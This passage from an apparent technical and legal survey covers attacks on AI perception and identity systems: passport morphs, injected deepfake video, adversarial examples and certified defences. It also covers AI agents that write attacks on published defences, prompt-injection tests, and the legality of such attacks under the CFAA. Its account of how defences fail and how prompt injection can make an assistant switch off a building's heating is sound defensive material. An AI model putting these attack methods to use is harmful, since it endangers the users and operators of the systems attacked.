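An agency has to choose how sensitive to make its detector. Ngan and Grother suggest that a passport office where morphs are rare could set the threshold so that its staff can review every alarm. With 5,000 applications a day, a false detection rate of 1% produces about 50 false alarms, and 0.3% produces about 15. If the staff can review only 20, the office needs the 0.3% setting and will miss more morphs. At an automated border gate, a morph detector adds its false alarms to those of the face matcher. To limit these, the gate could skip the morph check for passports from countries that photograph applicants under supervision.

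When a photograph in an application looks suspicious, staff can inspect it for traces of blending, check the file's metadata and compare it with the applicant's earlier photographs. They can also search the whole database for the face. At renewal, this search should return an honest applicant's old photographs with very high similarity scores. A morph tends to produce somewhat lower but still high scores, sometimes for two different people.

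At the border, an officer can take a new, high-quality photograph of the traveller. Call the passport photograph M, the gate photograph X and the new one Y. Ngan and Grother expect an honest traveller's scores to follow this order:

s(M, X) < s(M, Y) < s(X, Y)

The two photographs from the same day should be the most alike, and the better of them should match the passport more closely. If s(M, Y) is still far below the usual score for one person, and the passport is fairly new, the passport photograph may be a morph. Ageing, injury and surgery can also lower the score, so a low score does not prove morphing. Fingerprints or iris images stored in the passport make a better second check, because authorities usually collect them in person.

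Investigators may be able to recover the accomplice's face. In the ideal geometry, anyone with the morph's template m and the traveller's template a can calculate the accomplice's template as b = √2·m − a. In practice, "demorphing" software is designed to reconstruct a picture of the accomplice, and NIST has added a test for it.

### Taking the photograph under supervision

The most effective remedy is to stop applicants from supplying their own pictures. If a trained official takes the photograph and sends it directly to the issuing agency, the applicant has no chance to blend it. Ngan and Grother rate unattended photo booths and secure phone apps lower, since both can be attacked. A booth needs cryptographic protection against tampering and uploads, and a check for presentation attacks, because someone could hold up a tablet showing a blended photograph.

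Germany has gone further than most countries to prevent passport photo morphing. A 2020 law requires applicants to have the picture taken at the passport office or by a photographer who submits it digitally, as Biometric Update's *Germany bans passport photo morphing to prevent biometric spoofs at border checks* explains. The state-owned printer Bundesdruckerei has since installed capture devices at around 5,500 locations. In August 2025, however, offices captured only about half of the photographs on site, and the rest came from a digital camera, a scanner or the cloud. Staff must be able to see the devices at all times, which ruled out many lobbies and waiting areas.

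Supervision protects only new documents. A morphed passport issued the year before a country changes its rules may stay valid for most of a decade, and travellers will keep arriving with passports from countries that have not changed. Border agencies will therefore need morph detection for years after the last passport with an unsupervised photograph is issued.

### Why a liveness check can miss injected video

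A bank that opens accounts remotely cannot supervise the camera, because the applicant controls the phone. According to Biometric Update's *EAB 2026*, injection attacks are emerging as the key vulnerability in remote identity checks.

A liveness check computes its answer only from the video frames it receives. If an attacker injects exactly the frames that a real camera would have delivered, the check will give the same answer as it would for the camera, however much it is improved. A video of a real person, recorded during a legitimate session, may contain no paper edge, screen pattern or mask for the check to find.

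An artificial face is easier to detect because face-swapping software may leave flaws around the hairline or when a hand crosses the face. But a detector that looks for such flaws can miss injected video that doesn't contain them, and it may perform worse as fakes improve.

A tester can separate a system's ability to detect injected video from its ability to detect deepfakes by sending an unaltered recording of a consenting volunteer through the data channel instead of the camera. If the system accepts the recording, it does not verify that video comes from the camera. A supplier that tests only with poor deepfakes could report that its system stops nearly all injection attacks, even if the system never checks where the video came from.

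A certificate under the liveness standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, is little evidence that a system can detect injection. A separate European technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers the detection of injected biometric data. Buyers should ask for results under both.

### Device checks, signed capture and random challenges

A device check looks for signs that someone has tampered with the phone or that the video comes from software instead of a physical camera. The attacker holds the device that supplies this evidence, so the evidence may be false. The check is stronger if a protected chip in the phone signs the report, and weaker in a web browser, where the company can learn much less about the device. The check can also reject honest people who use an external webcam or an unusual phone.

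Signed capture attaches proof of origin to the image. The company's server first sends a fresh random number r. Protected hardware in the device, which holds a secret key k, then computes:

signature = Sign(k, image, r)

The server checks the signature with a matching public key. If anyone changes a single pixel, the signature no longer matches, and an old recording fails because it carries an old r. The camera must sign the frames itself, because if an ordinary app signs them after receiving them, an attacker can replace them first and obtain a valid signature on false video. Even a valid signature proves only which camera took the picture, so it can't rule out that the camera was pointed at a screen.

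Random challenges make an active liveness check unpredictable by varying the order of the head movements or of the colours flashed at the face. With three challenges in a row and four possibilities for each, a recording made in advance has a one in 64 chance of matching. Random challenges are much weaker against live face replacement, in which software changes the fraudster's face as they perform the movements, because the fraudster doesn't have to guess the sequence in advance. The challenge may still expose a flaw in the altered face, particularly if the face must react within a fraction of a second.

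| | Old recording, injected | Live face replacement, injected | Live face replacement, shown on a screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive liveness check | May accept it | May notice flaws in the face | May notice flaws or the screen |
| Device check | May notice the false source | May notice the false source | Finds nothing wrong |
| Signed capture at the camera | Rejects it | Rejects it | Accepts the signature |
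| Random challenge | Usually rejects it | May accept it | May accept it |

No row covers all three attacks, so a remote check needs at least one measure that protects the channel and one that examines the scene. Testers should try each attack against each defence alone and with the others switched on, because one strong defence can hide another that does nothing.

### The arrest in Murcia

In August 2026 Spain's National Police arrested a man in Murcia who had allegedly used an AI face mask to obtain electronic signature certificates, as Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA que utilizaba para obtener* (2026) reported. The holder of such a certificate can sign documents with legal effect, so a fraudulently obtained one can be worth more to a criminal than access to a single bank account.

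SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) describes 38 alleged attempts to impersonate 30 people. The target company was authorised to issue certificates and checked applicants by live video. The suspect is accused of combining face-changing software with altered photographs and forged documents, and of using lighting to imitate the documents' security features. Police seized an encrypted laptop, phones and storage devices. The case also involved more than 320 phone lines on 24 devices, many of them registered under stolen identities. OECD's *AI Deepfake Used for Identity Fraud Uncovered After System Malfunction in Murcia* (2026) gives the number of identities as "over 30", but its summary is AI-generated.

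The man was caught because the software failed for a moment and the camera recorded his own face. Someone whose software never failed would not appear in a police report, so the case is poor evidence that such fraud usually gets caught. The figure of 38 is the number of attempts, and we cannot calculate a success rate from it without knowing how many certificates the company issued.

The case suggests that a checking company could look for devices, lighting or document styles shared between identities, as well as checking the face. Thirty identities with such features in common are suspicious as a group, even if each video looks convincing. The earlier $77 million fraud on a Chinese tax office also involved both stolen photographs and deepfakes.

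Reports from outside the police and courts deserve less weight. Disrupts' *Fintech built its front door around a face* mentions a deepfake fraudster who opened 46 accounts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. The article was drafted with AI and features the founder of Cyberette, a security vendor, so the claim needs checking against court records and is not as well documented as the Spanish case.

### How many alarms are real

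Attacks are rare compared with honest applications, and this makes even a good detector produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company runs a million checks, of which 1,000 are attacks. Its detector misses 5% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of genuine users:

| | Number | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Genuine users | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |

The detector catches 950 attacks but also flags 9,990 genuine users, so only 8.7% of its alarms are correct. If the company refused everyone flagged, it would turn away more than ten genuine users for every attacker it stopped. If attacks were a hundred times rarer, about one alarm in a thousand would be correct.

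Reducing false alarms increases the share of alarms that are real attacks far more than catching the last few attacks does. If the detector caught all 1,000 attacks but still flagged 1% of genuine users, that share would rise only to 9.1%. If it still missed 5% of attacks but flagged just 0.1% of genuine users, the share would rise to 49%.

A second check on the flagged cases has a similar effect. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, about 100 genuine users and 902 attacks remain flagged, so 90% of the remaining alarms are real. However, another 48 attacks get through. Independent errors are also hard to achieve. Two detectors that examine the same video may both fail because of a poor camera, whereas a visit to a branch or a call to a known phone number adds different evidence.

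The 5% miss rate applies to one attempt. If an attacker can make 38 independent attempts, the number police allege in Murcia, the chance that at least one gets past the detector is 1 − 0.95^38, or 86%. An alarm gives little protection if it only ends the session and allows another try. The system has to record the alarm against the device, the document and the identity, and take it into account in later attempts.

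### Why vendors' growth figures are weak evidence

Companies that sell identity checks often publish high growth rates for attacks. Ventas de Seguridad's *Deepfake media attacks increased by 672% in 2023* (2024) takes its headline figure from a report by the vendor iProov. That increase could be from 25 attacks to 193, or from 25,000 to 193,000. Without the starting number and the number of checks, a bank cannot use the figure to estimate how many attacks to expect.

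Such a count can also grow when the number of attacks per customer does not. If a vendor doubles its customers, and a better detector catches 90% of attacks instead of 30%, it will record six times as many attacks, a rise of 500%, although each customer faces as many as before. Companies also define attacks differently, so one may count every blocked video and another only confirmed fraud. Singal (2026) reports in *Beyond ‘deepfake’* that researchers from the verification company Persona and the University at Buffalo have proposed a shared vocabulary for selfie fraud. Vendors also have a commercial interest in reporting alarming numbers.

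Official bodies sometimes repeat these numbers, which makes them look better supported than they are. For example, *Fraudes con IA*, a presentation by Spain's central bank, the Banco de España, cites a security company's blog for the figure that fraud rose by more than 3,000% in 2023.

A bank that wants to know its risk should count attempts, alarms and confirmed attacks per million checks, and record each time it changes detectors. It should also have investigators examine a random sample of accepted applications, because the accepted applications include the attacks its detector missed.

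## Choosing defences and checking that they hold

A developer can strengthen the model itself or surround it with other checks. Defences built into the model are either empirical or certified. An empirical defence has withstood the attacks that testers have tried so far. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's answer for a given image. A buyer needs to look at the limit as closely as the proof, because a model that provably resists faint changes may still fail against a sticker.

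### Adversarial training

The most widely studied empirical defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: E[max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S]

The inner part is the attacker's search for the most damaging change. The outer part is the developer's choice of parameters θ that keep the resulting loss low, on average over the training data. In practice, the training program alternates between the two. It uses projected gradient descent to find damaging changes to a batch of images, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images.

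Danskin's theorem supports this procedure because it implies that adjusting the model to reduce the loss at the worst change also reduces the worst-case loss. But the theorem assumes a smooth loss and the true worst change, while the program finds only an approximate one. Adversarial training therefore has no guarantee of working, and its strength has to be measured.

Each attack step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training update, so training with seven steps takes roughly eight times as much computing as normal. The finished model runs at its usual speed.

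The larger cost is usually accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests hardened image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 of its models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model for each image collection:

| Images and budget | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
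|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The method has improved a lot since 2017, when Mądry and colleagues' network kept 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, under a weaker attack. But an invisible change still makes the best ImageNet model misclassify about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

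The best ordinary models are more accurate than hardened ones partly because they use better designs. When Bunzel compared ImageNet models of the same design, the hardened ones were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate. That is nearly twice the 4.5-point loss that a bank could accept under the formula from Raff and colleagues if one in 1,000 applications were an attack and each fraud cost 50 times as much as an ordinary error. Matching faces is a different task, so the bank would need to measure the loss of accuracy on its own system, but it shouldn't assume that hardening is worthwhile.

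The training also covers only the changes in S, so a developer worried about stickers has to include them in S. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that training only on changes within an L∞ bound, which limits how far each value may move, gives limited protection when the attacker's change is measured differently.

### Randomised smoothing

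Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g with a provable guarantee. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs f on each and returns the most common answer:

g(x) = the class that f is most likely to return for x + noise

The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, separately for each input value. Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change with an L2 size below R can alter the answer, where:

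R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.99 becomes 2.33 and 0.01 becomes −2.33. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The proof works because an attack only moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. If the move is short compared with the spread of the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the overall mix of f's answers cannot change much. With two classes, a change of size d can reduce the probability of the right answer to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). In the example, this lower bound falls to 50% when d is 1.16, and beyond that the other class can win. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

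A radius of 1.16 is small for an image. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, each value can change by up to 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003, which is less than one brightness level.

A sticker concentrates its change in one place. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each, which gives an L2 size of √3, or about 1.73, and that is outside the certified radius. A sticker covering 2% of the image changes about 3,000 values. If each changes by half the scale, the L2 size is about 27, more than 20 times the radius. Certifying against a change that large with the same probabilities would take noise about 12 times as strong as the whole range from black to white, and no classifier could recognise anything through it.

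The guarantee also takes a lot of computation. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the system has to estimate it from samples. Showing with 99.9% confidence that p_A is at least 0.99 takes 688 noisy copies of the input, and the model must give the same answer on all of them. For a car camera that delivers 20 frames a second, the model would have to run nearly 14,000 times a second.

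In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet, a smoothed classifier correctly labelled 57% of unaltered images, and for 37% of the images its label was provably correct under any change up to a radius of 1. These accuracies are out of date, but the formula and its limits still hold.

### Certified defences against patches

A mask-based proof is better suited to stickers. PatchCleanser (2022) masks parts of the image and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. The masks are large enough, and overlap enough, that wherever the attacker puts a patch of the permitted size, at least one mask hides it completely.

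The system runs the classifier once with each mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. If they disagree, it takes each masked image that gave a minority answer and tries different second masks on it, one at a time. If a minority answer stays the same whichever second mask is added, the system returns it. Otherwise, it returns the majority answer.

If the classifier gets the clean image right under every pair of masks, the system must return the right answer after an attacker adds a patch, whatever is printed on it. The mask that covers the patch removes all trace of the attack, so the classifier gives the right answer with that mask and any second one. If some other mask leads to a wrong answer, the system rejects that answer, because one of the second masks will cover the patch and give the right one. To certify an image with k masks, the tester checks k(k + 1)/2 combinations,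 which is 666 for 36 masks.

According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the pixels. But Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* that it certified only 4.8% of 2,000 German traffic signs when paired with a normally trained network. A mask that can hide a patch can also hide the digits on a speed limit sign, making signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same.

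They retrained the network on signs with pairs of masks already in place, and left the rest of the method unchanged:

| Network with PatchCleanser | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under a computed patch | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 96.1% | 74.6% | 4.8% |
| Training with masks | 93.7% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

The normally trained network scored slightly higher under attack without the defence (76.6%), so adding a certified defence to an unsuitable model can make it worse. The attack that produced the 85.7% figure targeted only the network and ignored the masks. A better attack could lower that figure, but not below the certified 60.0%.

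The proof covers one square patch of up to 2.4% of the image, or about 12 cm across on a 75 cm wide sign that fills the picture. It does not cover two separate stickers, like those in the well-known stop-sign attack, or a larger poster. Saxena and colleagues tested only digital patches on pictures of single signs, but a car must first find the sign.

None of these methods helps much against a deepfake injected into a bank's identity check. The fraudster replaces the whole face, so there is no small change or patch for them to counter. The bank needs to protect the data channel instead.

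### Why so many published defences fell

An adaptive attack is one designed to defeat a particular defence. Many defences looked strong only because their inventors had tested them with attacks that weren't adaptive.

The most common cause is gradient masking, in which the defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker but does not remove the adversarial examples. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of a few values before the image reaches the model. The output then changes in steps, and the gradient between steps is zero, so an attack that follows the gradient makes no progress. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding and use it to get past the defence.

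Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted by a leading conference in 2018, all presented as able to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the limits on the attacker specified for each defence. Some defences masked the gradient with steps like those in the example. Others added randomness, which an attacker can average out, or passed the image through so many calculations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking.

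Researchers then began to report adaptive tests of their own defences, but often did them badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 13 defences whose inventors had tried to attack them adaptively. Standard attacks also exposed weak testing. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that AutoAttack's inventors ran it on 49 defences in 2020 and found lower accuracy under attack than originally reported for all but one, with differences of more than 30 percentage points for eight.

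Sometimes a defence appeared to work because of a programming error. A paper at a major security conference claimed over 90% accuracy under attack for a defence called Sabre. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) traced the result to mistakes in the test code, which could be fixed by changing one to three lines. With the mistakes fixed, the defence gave no protection.

Newer results are mixed. *TARO* (2026) tested two defences that use an image generator to clean each picture before classification, using only 64 images. Both fell to 0.0% accuracy under an adaptive attack called DiffBreak. DiffBreak makes changes that are meant to look natural and do not keep to the usual pixel budget, so the result does not refute the robustness claimed for those defences within that budget, though a real attacker would ignore the budget too. *Keep It Real* (2025) examined defences that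 compress and rebuild the image. One appeared strong because of masking, while those that rebuilt the most realistic images lost little accuracy under several adaptive attacks.

Masking can arise even when nobody has added a defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found it in models that read marks on ballots. Ordinary attacks failed only because the models were so confident that the computer rounded their gradients to zero, much as with defensive distillation.

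AI agents can now automate some adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 could not be automated. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the code of published defences and asked them to write attacks. Together, the best agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of simplified versions written as exercises. In an earlier version of the study, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted a defence as broken when its accuracy fell below half its normal level, and the agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

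The agents often failed for reasons that had little to do with security. In the earlier version, the best single model could not get 20 of the 51 real defences into a form it could run, and no model broke any of the 16 that used an outdated software library. AI models have become much better at such programming since then, so an attacker today could probably do better than 37%.

Attacks on language models are also now partly automated. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote attack algorithms more effective than over 30 earlier ones, and argues that every defence should at least be tested this way. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that human experts still often beat automated attacks on these models, so a buyer should want both kinds of test.

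### A procedure for an adaptive test

The checklist by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, remains a good basis for a test. Adapted for a buyer, it gives this procedure:

1. Start from the threat model, and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The developer may keep secret only what it can easily replace, such as a key or fresh random numbers.
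2. Measure accuracy without any attack, with the defence on and off. If the defence rejects suspicious inputs, count the honest ones it rejects.
3. Attack an undefended copy of the model first. If the attack fails there, the test itself is faulty.
4. Attack the complete system, including any cleaning, detection or randomness. Work out why existing attacks might fail against this defence, and design new ones to avoid that problem.
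5. Add different kinds of attack, including transfer from a similar model and at least one that does not use gradients.
6. Check the results for signs of masking.
7. Give the system to testers who did not build it and who gain nothing if it passes. Repeat the test after every change to the model or the defence.

Most signs of masking are results that ought to be impossible:

| Expected result | What a different result suggests |
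|---|---|
| Many small steps do more damage than one large step | The search is getting stuck |
| White-box attacks beat black-box attacks | The gradient is misleading |
| A larger budget gives a higher success rate | The attack is not using its budget |
| With no limit on the change, every attack succeeds | The attack is faulty |
| Random changes find nothing that the gradient attack missed | The gradient is misleading |
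| Doubling the number of steps makes no difference | The tester stopped too early |

The tester should score each image by the attack that works best on it. Suppose one attack fools the model on 40 of 100 images and another fools it on 30 of the remaining 60. A supplier who reports accuracy under the stronger attack will say 60%, but an attacker who can try both will reduce accuracy to 30%.

A standard test such as AutoAttack is a useful first step. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one RobustBench model kept 48.4% accuracy under 100 steps of projected gradient descent but only 42.4% under AutoAttack. RobustBench restricts the kinds of model it includes so that a standard attack gives reliable results, and it also accepts adaptive attacks. A product with unusual cleaning or detection steps may fall outside those restrictions, in which case a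 good AutoAttack score is much weaker evidence of robustness.

Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could satisfy their whole checklist. A buyer should therefore assume that the model will sometimes be fooled, and ask what the rest of the system does when that happens. *AutoDojo* (2026) used adaptive attacks to test ten defences against prompt injection, and the ones that still gave protection were mainly those built into the surrounding system.

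### Several kinds of sensor

A car with cameras, lidar and radar can compare what they detect, and an attacker may then have to deceive more than one of them. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose an attacker can fool each sensor 30% of the time, independently of the others:

| The car reacts to an object when | Attacker hides a real object | Attacker creates a false one |
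|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors detects it | 9% | 51% |
| Both of two sensors detect it | 51% | 9% |
| At least two of three sensors detect it | 22% | 22% |

With two sensors, the rule that protects best against hiding attacks protects worst against appearing attacks, so an attacker who knows the rule can choose the easier one. Three sensors protect better than one against both kinds of attack, but only if they fail independently. A life-size dummy at the roadside, for example, can deceive both a camera and lidar because it looks like a person and has the right shape.

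Extra sensors also help only with what they can measure. Lidar can confirm that there is a flat plate on a pole, but it's of little use when a sticker has changed the number on the plate. A stored map can help in that case, although it will be wrong wherever road workers have put up a temporary sign.

An attacker can also disable one sensor so that the car relies on the others. If the car continues at full speed after losing its lidar, it depends on its cameras alone. Testers should therefore repeat the camera attacks with each of the other sensors disabled in turn.

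### Plausibility checks and limits on attempts

A plausibility check compares the model's output with information the system already has. A car can flag a 5 km/h limit on a motorway, or a pedestrian who suddenly appears in the middle of a lane. The check needs some tolerance, because sensors are noisy and unusual events happen on roads.

The attacker can stay within that tolerance. If a car accepts any object that moves less than half a metre between frames, then at 20 frames a second an attacker can shift a false object almost 10 metres in a second without raising an alarm. The attack that gradually led a simulated car to another destination succeeded in a similar way, because each movement looked normal. Checks over longer periods, such as whether the car is still on its planned route, are harder to evade. A strict check can also be dangerous, because the car may ignore a real person who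 has just fallen off a lorry.

Limits on attempts work best against attackers who need feedback. In a test on a malware detector, *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) found that two black-box attacks used about 1,900 and 2,800 queries on average, and succeeded only 19% and 24% of the time. If each account allowed ten attempts, an attacker would need roughly 190 to 280 accounts per attack. Malware detection is a different task, but the same calculation applies to a face check.

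Attackers can get round the limit by buying accounts in bulk or by practising on a surrogate model, after which they may need only a few queries. They can also use the limit to lock out honest users. If five failed face checks lock an account, anyone who knows a customer's username can fail five times on purpose. A bank can reduce this risk by blocking the device that made the attempts and leaving the customer another way in, such as a visit to a branch. Attackers can then target that route too, so it needs checks at least as strong as the face check.

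### Safe stopping and its abuse

When a driverless car can no longer rely on its sensors, it can slow down and stop. This prevents many crashes, but it gives an attacker a simple way to halt the car.

Designers have good reason to make cars stop easily. Let p be the probability that an object ahead is real, C the cost of hitting it and D the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping is the better choice when pC > (1 − p)D, which means when:

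p > D / (C + D)

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever it estimates the probability of a collision at more than about 0.1%. An attacker who wants to halt the car therefore only has to make a collision seem slightly possible, whereas one who wants it to hit someone has to make driving on seem almost certainly safe. Raising the threshold would make the first attack harder and the second easier.

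The formula treats each stop separately, but a fleet's stopped cars share a limited number of remote assistants. Suppose an operator has five assistants, and each needs six minutes to check a stopped car and restart it. Together they can clear 50 cars an hour. If attackers cause 80 stops an hour, the queue grows by 30 an hour, and after two hours 60 cars are blocking the streets and may be holding up ambulances. An attacker who can interfere with something all the cars share, such as a map service or a satellite signal, might stop the whole fleet at once.

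Stopping can also be dangerous, as when a vehicle braked for a phantom obstacle created by a mirror and the car behind hit it. So the car should have milder responses, such as slowing down while it checks again from a different angle, or pulling over to the kerb instead of stopping in the lane. If several cars stop at the same place, the operator can send someone to look and route the others around it. Attackers may then try to close a street by faking a few stops there, but this is less harmful than halting the fleet.

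Other systems have no obviously safe state. A drone can't stop in mid-air for long, and it may have to land among people. Doors that unlock when the system fails let people escape from a fire but also let burglars in. The designer has to decide for each door whether it would be worse for it to stay locked or to unlock, and the tester should assume that an attacker will make the system fail.

### Human review

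Human reviewers can catch mistakes that no model would notice, but their time is limited and an attacker can waste it. Suppose a bank's staff can review 200 applications a day. On a normal day the system flags 150, ten of which are fraudulent, and the staff check all 150. A gang then submits 850 crude fakes that the system is certain to flag. If the staff pick 200 of the 1,000 flagged applications at random, each of the original ten frauds has a 20% chance of being reviewed.

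The outcome of the other 800 cases depends on the bank's default. If it accepts applications that nobody has reviewed in time, about eight of the ten serious frauds get through. If it refuses them, the gang has shut out most of the 140 honest applicants whom the system flagged by mistake. The bank can do better by holding unreviewed cases, grouping near-identical fakes so that staff can reject them together, and reviewing the most valuable accounts first.

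Reviewers must also be able to detect the attack. Border guards often fail to spot a good morph, and a reviewer watching injected video is shown the same false face that the model receives. Reviewers help most when they can get evidence that the attacker does not control, for example by calling a number already on file or looking through a second camera. The operator should test reviewers as it tests the model, by mixing known attacks into their normal work and measuring how many they catch on a busy day.

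## When disrupting an AI-controlled system is a crime

Putting a sticker on a stop sign can break several laws, most of which don't concern computers, such as those against vandalism, interfering with road signs and, if someone dies, manslaughter. Computer-crime law matters most when these laws don't cover an attack, for example when an attacker shines a light at a sensor without damaging anything.

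### The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, element by element

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1986 to punish people who break into computers. Much of the Act concerns access without permission, and nobody gains access to a car by defacing a sign. The provision that comes closest to the stop sign, section 1030(a)(5)(A), does not mention access. A prosecutor has to prove that the defendant:

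- knowingly caused the transmission of a program, information, code or command
- intentionally caused damage as a result
- had no authorisation to cause that damage
- damaged a protected computer.

A robotaxi is almost certainly a **protected computer**. The Act's definition of a computer covers nearly any fast data-processing device and excludes only devices such as typewriters and pocket calculators. The Act protects any computer used in or affecting interstate commerce or communication. Calo and colleagues describe an appeals court ruling that counted a mobile phone as a computer, partly because it ran software and kept a count of calls. The stop sign is not a computer, so harm to the sign itself doesn't count.

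**Transmission.** The transmitted information need not be malicious code. In *Fink v. Time Warner Cable* (2011), customers complained that the company had sent "reset packets" to their computers to slow down file sharing, and the court found that sending such harmless-looking data could violate the Act. A person who alters a sign causes false information to reach the car, but only because the sign reflects light into the car's camera, as every object in the street does.

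**Damage.** The Act defines damage as an impairment of the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A prosecutor could argue that the car's information has lost integrity because it recorded "speed limit 45" at a stop sign. The defence would reply that the software is unchanged and the camera recorded what was in front of it. Courts have accepted that overloading a system damages it. In *Pulte Homes* (2011), where the defendants had swamped a business with calls and emails, the court held that reducing a company's ability to use its data or systems was damage. That reasoning suits attacks that stop a car better than attacks that make it misread a sign and drive on.

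**Without authorisation.** In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), an IT administrator with permission to use his employer's whole system deleted files before resigning, and argued that he had been authorised. The appeals court held that he needed permission for the damage itself. In a case about a car, the defence might argue that the maker has authorised anyone to show things to the camera, since it is open to anything in view. *Thomas* is a strong answer, because no carmaker gives strangers permission to make its cars run stop signs.

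The basic offence is a misdemeanour punishable by up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to ten years if the attack causes one of several listed harms, such as losses of $5,000 in a year, a physical injury, a threat to public safety, or damage to ten or more protected computers in a year. It rises to 20 years for serious injury and to life for a death, if the offender was at least reckless about causing that result. An attack on a stop sign would usually threaten public safety, so the dispute would be about the elements of the offence rather than these thresholds.

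### The arguments over the stop sign

Calo and colleagues test the Act on a hypothetical case. An engineer at a driverless-car company discovers how to deface a stop sign so that a car speeds up. The founder suspends the company's own fleet and defaces signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars misses a stop sign and hits another vehicle, injuring someone.

The prosecution could argue that the founder caused information to pass from the sign to the car and created a danger to the public. If the founder had instead broken into the car and altered its firmware to cause the same crash, the Act would almost certainly apply, and it seems odd for guilt to depend on the method. The best precedent for the prosecution is *United States v. Mitra* (2005). Mitra used radio signals to jam the system that dispatched police and emergency services in Madison, Wisconsin. He had not broken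 into the system, but the court held that sending the signal was a transmission under the Act. Calo and colleagues observe that courts read the Act more broadly when public safety is at stake.

The defence can point out that the founder bypassed no security measure and broke no terms of service. Calo and colleagues think it is a stretch to treat a small change in the visible world as a transmission comparable to a denial-of-service attack, which floods a system until it cannot respond. The defence's best precedent is *United States v. Kane*, in which a gambler found that pressing the buttons of a video poker machine in a certain order made it declare him the winner. The court accepted that the machine was a protected computer but refused to hold him liable under the Act, because he had not bypassed any security protection.

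Neither precedent fits the sticker on the sign well. Mitra sent a signal to equipment built to receive radio messages and blocked other people's messages, whereas a sticker sends no signal and blocks nothing. His conduct is much closer to firing a laser at a lidar or jamming a radar. Kane's case helps the defence less than it appears to, because the dispute was about access, which section 1030(a)(5)(A) does not require, and the casino had invited Kane to press the buttons. The ruling is also unpublished, which limits its force as precedent.

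Calo and colleagues call the two sides about equally strong. A later panel at the Black Hat security conference leaned towards the defence, according to SC Media's *Hacking laws are a round hole for machine learning's square peg*. The speakers included Kendra Albert of Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, the security writer Bruce Schneier and the law professor Jonathon Penney. They thought data poisoning would cause damage under the Act but tricking a trained model would not. They also thought companies might do better with contract law, which could cover any kind of attack if the terms of service are well written. But contract law wouldn't help against someone who never agreed to the terms, such as a stranger who tricks a system with tape.

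Other attacks fit the Act better. False frames injected into a car's data channel are plainly a transmission, and they corrupt the data that the detector relies on. A prompt injection emailed to a building's control system is also a transmission, and its text may literally be a command. If it switches off the heating, the prosecutor can point to a system that has become unavailable. The defence could still say that the assistant did what it was built to do by reading messages and operating devices. Calo and colleagues raise the same objection in another invented case, where an abusive former partner hides a voice command in a television advertisement and the victim's phone publishes her location. The phone was designed to accept voice commands, so the harm arguably came through an authorised route.

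### What *Van Buren* changed

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a Georgia police sergeant had not exceeded his authorised access when he took money to look up a number plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose. The majority compared access to a gate that is either up or down. Under the ruling, a person exceeds authorised access only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders.

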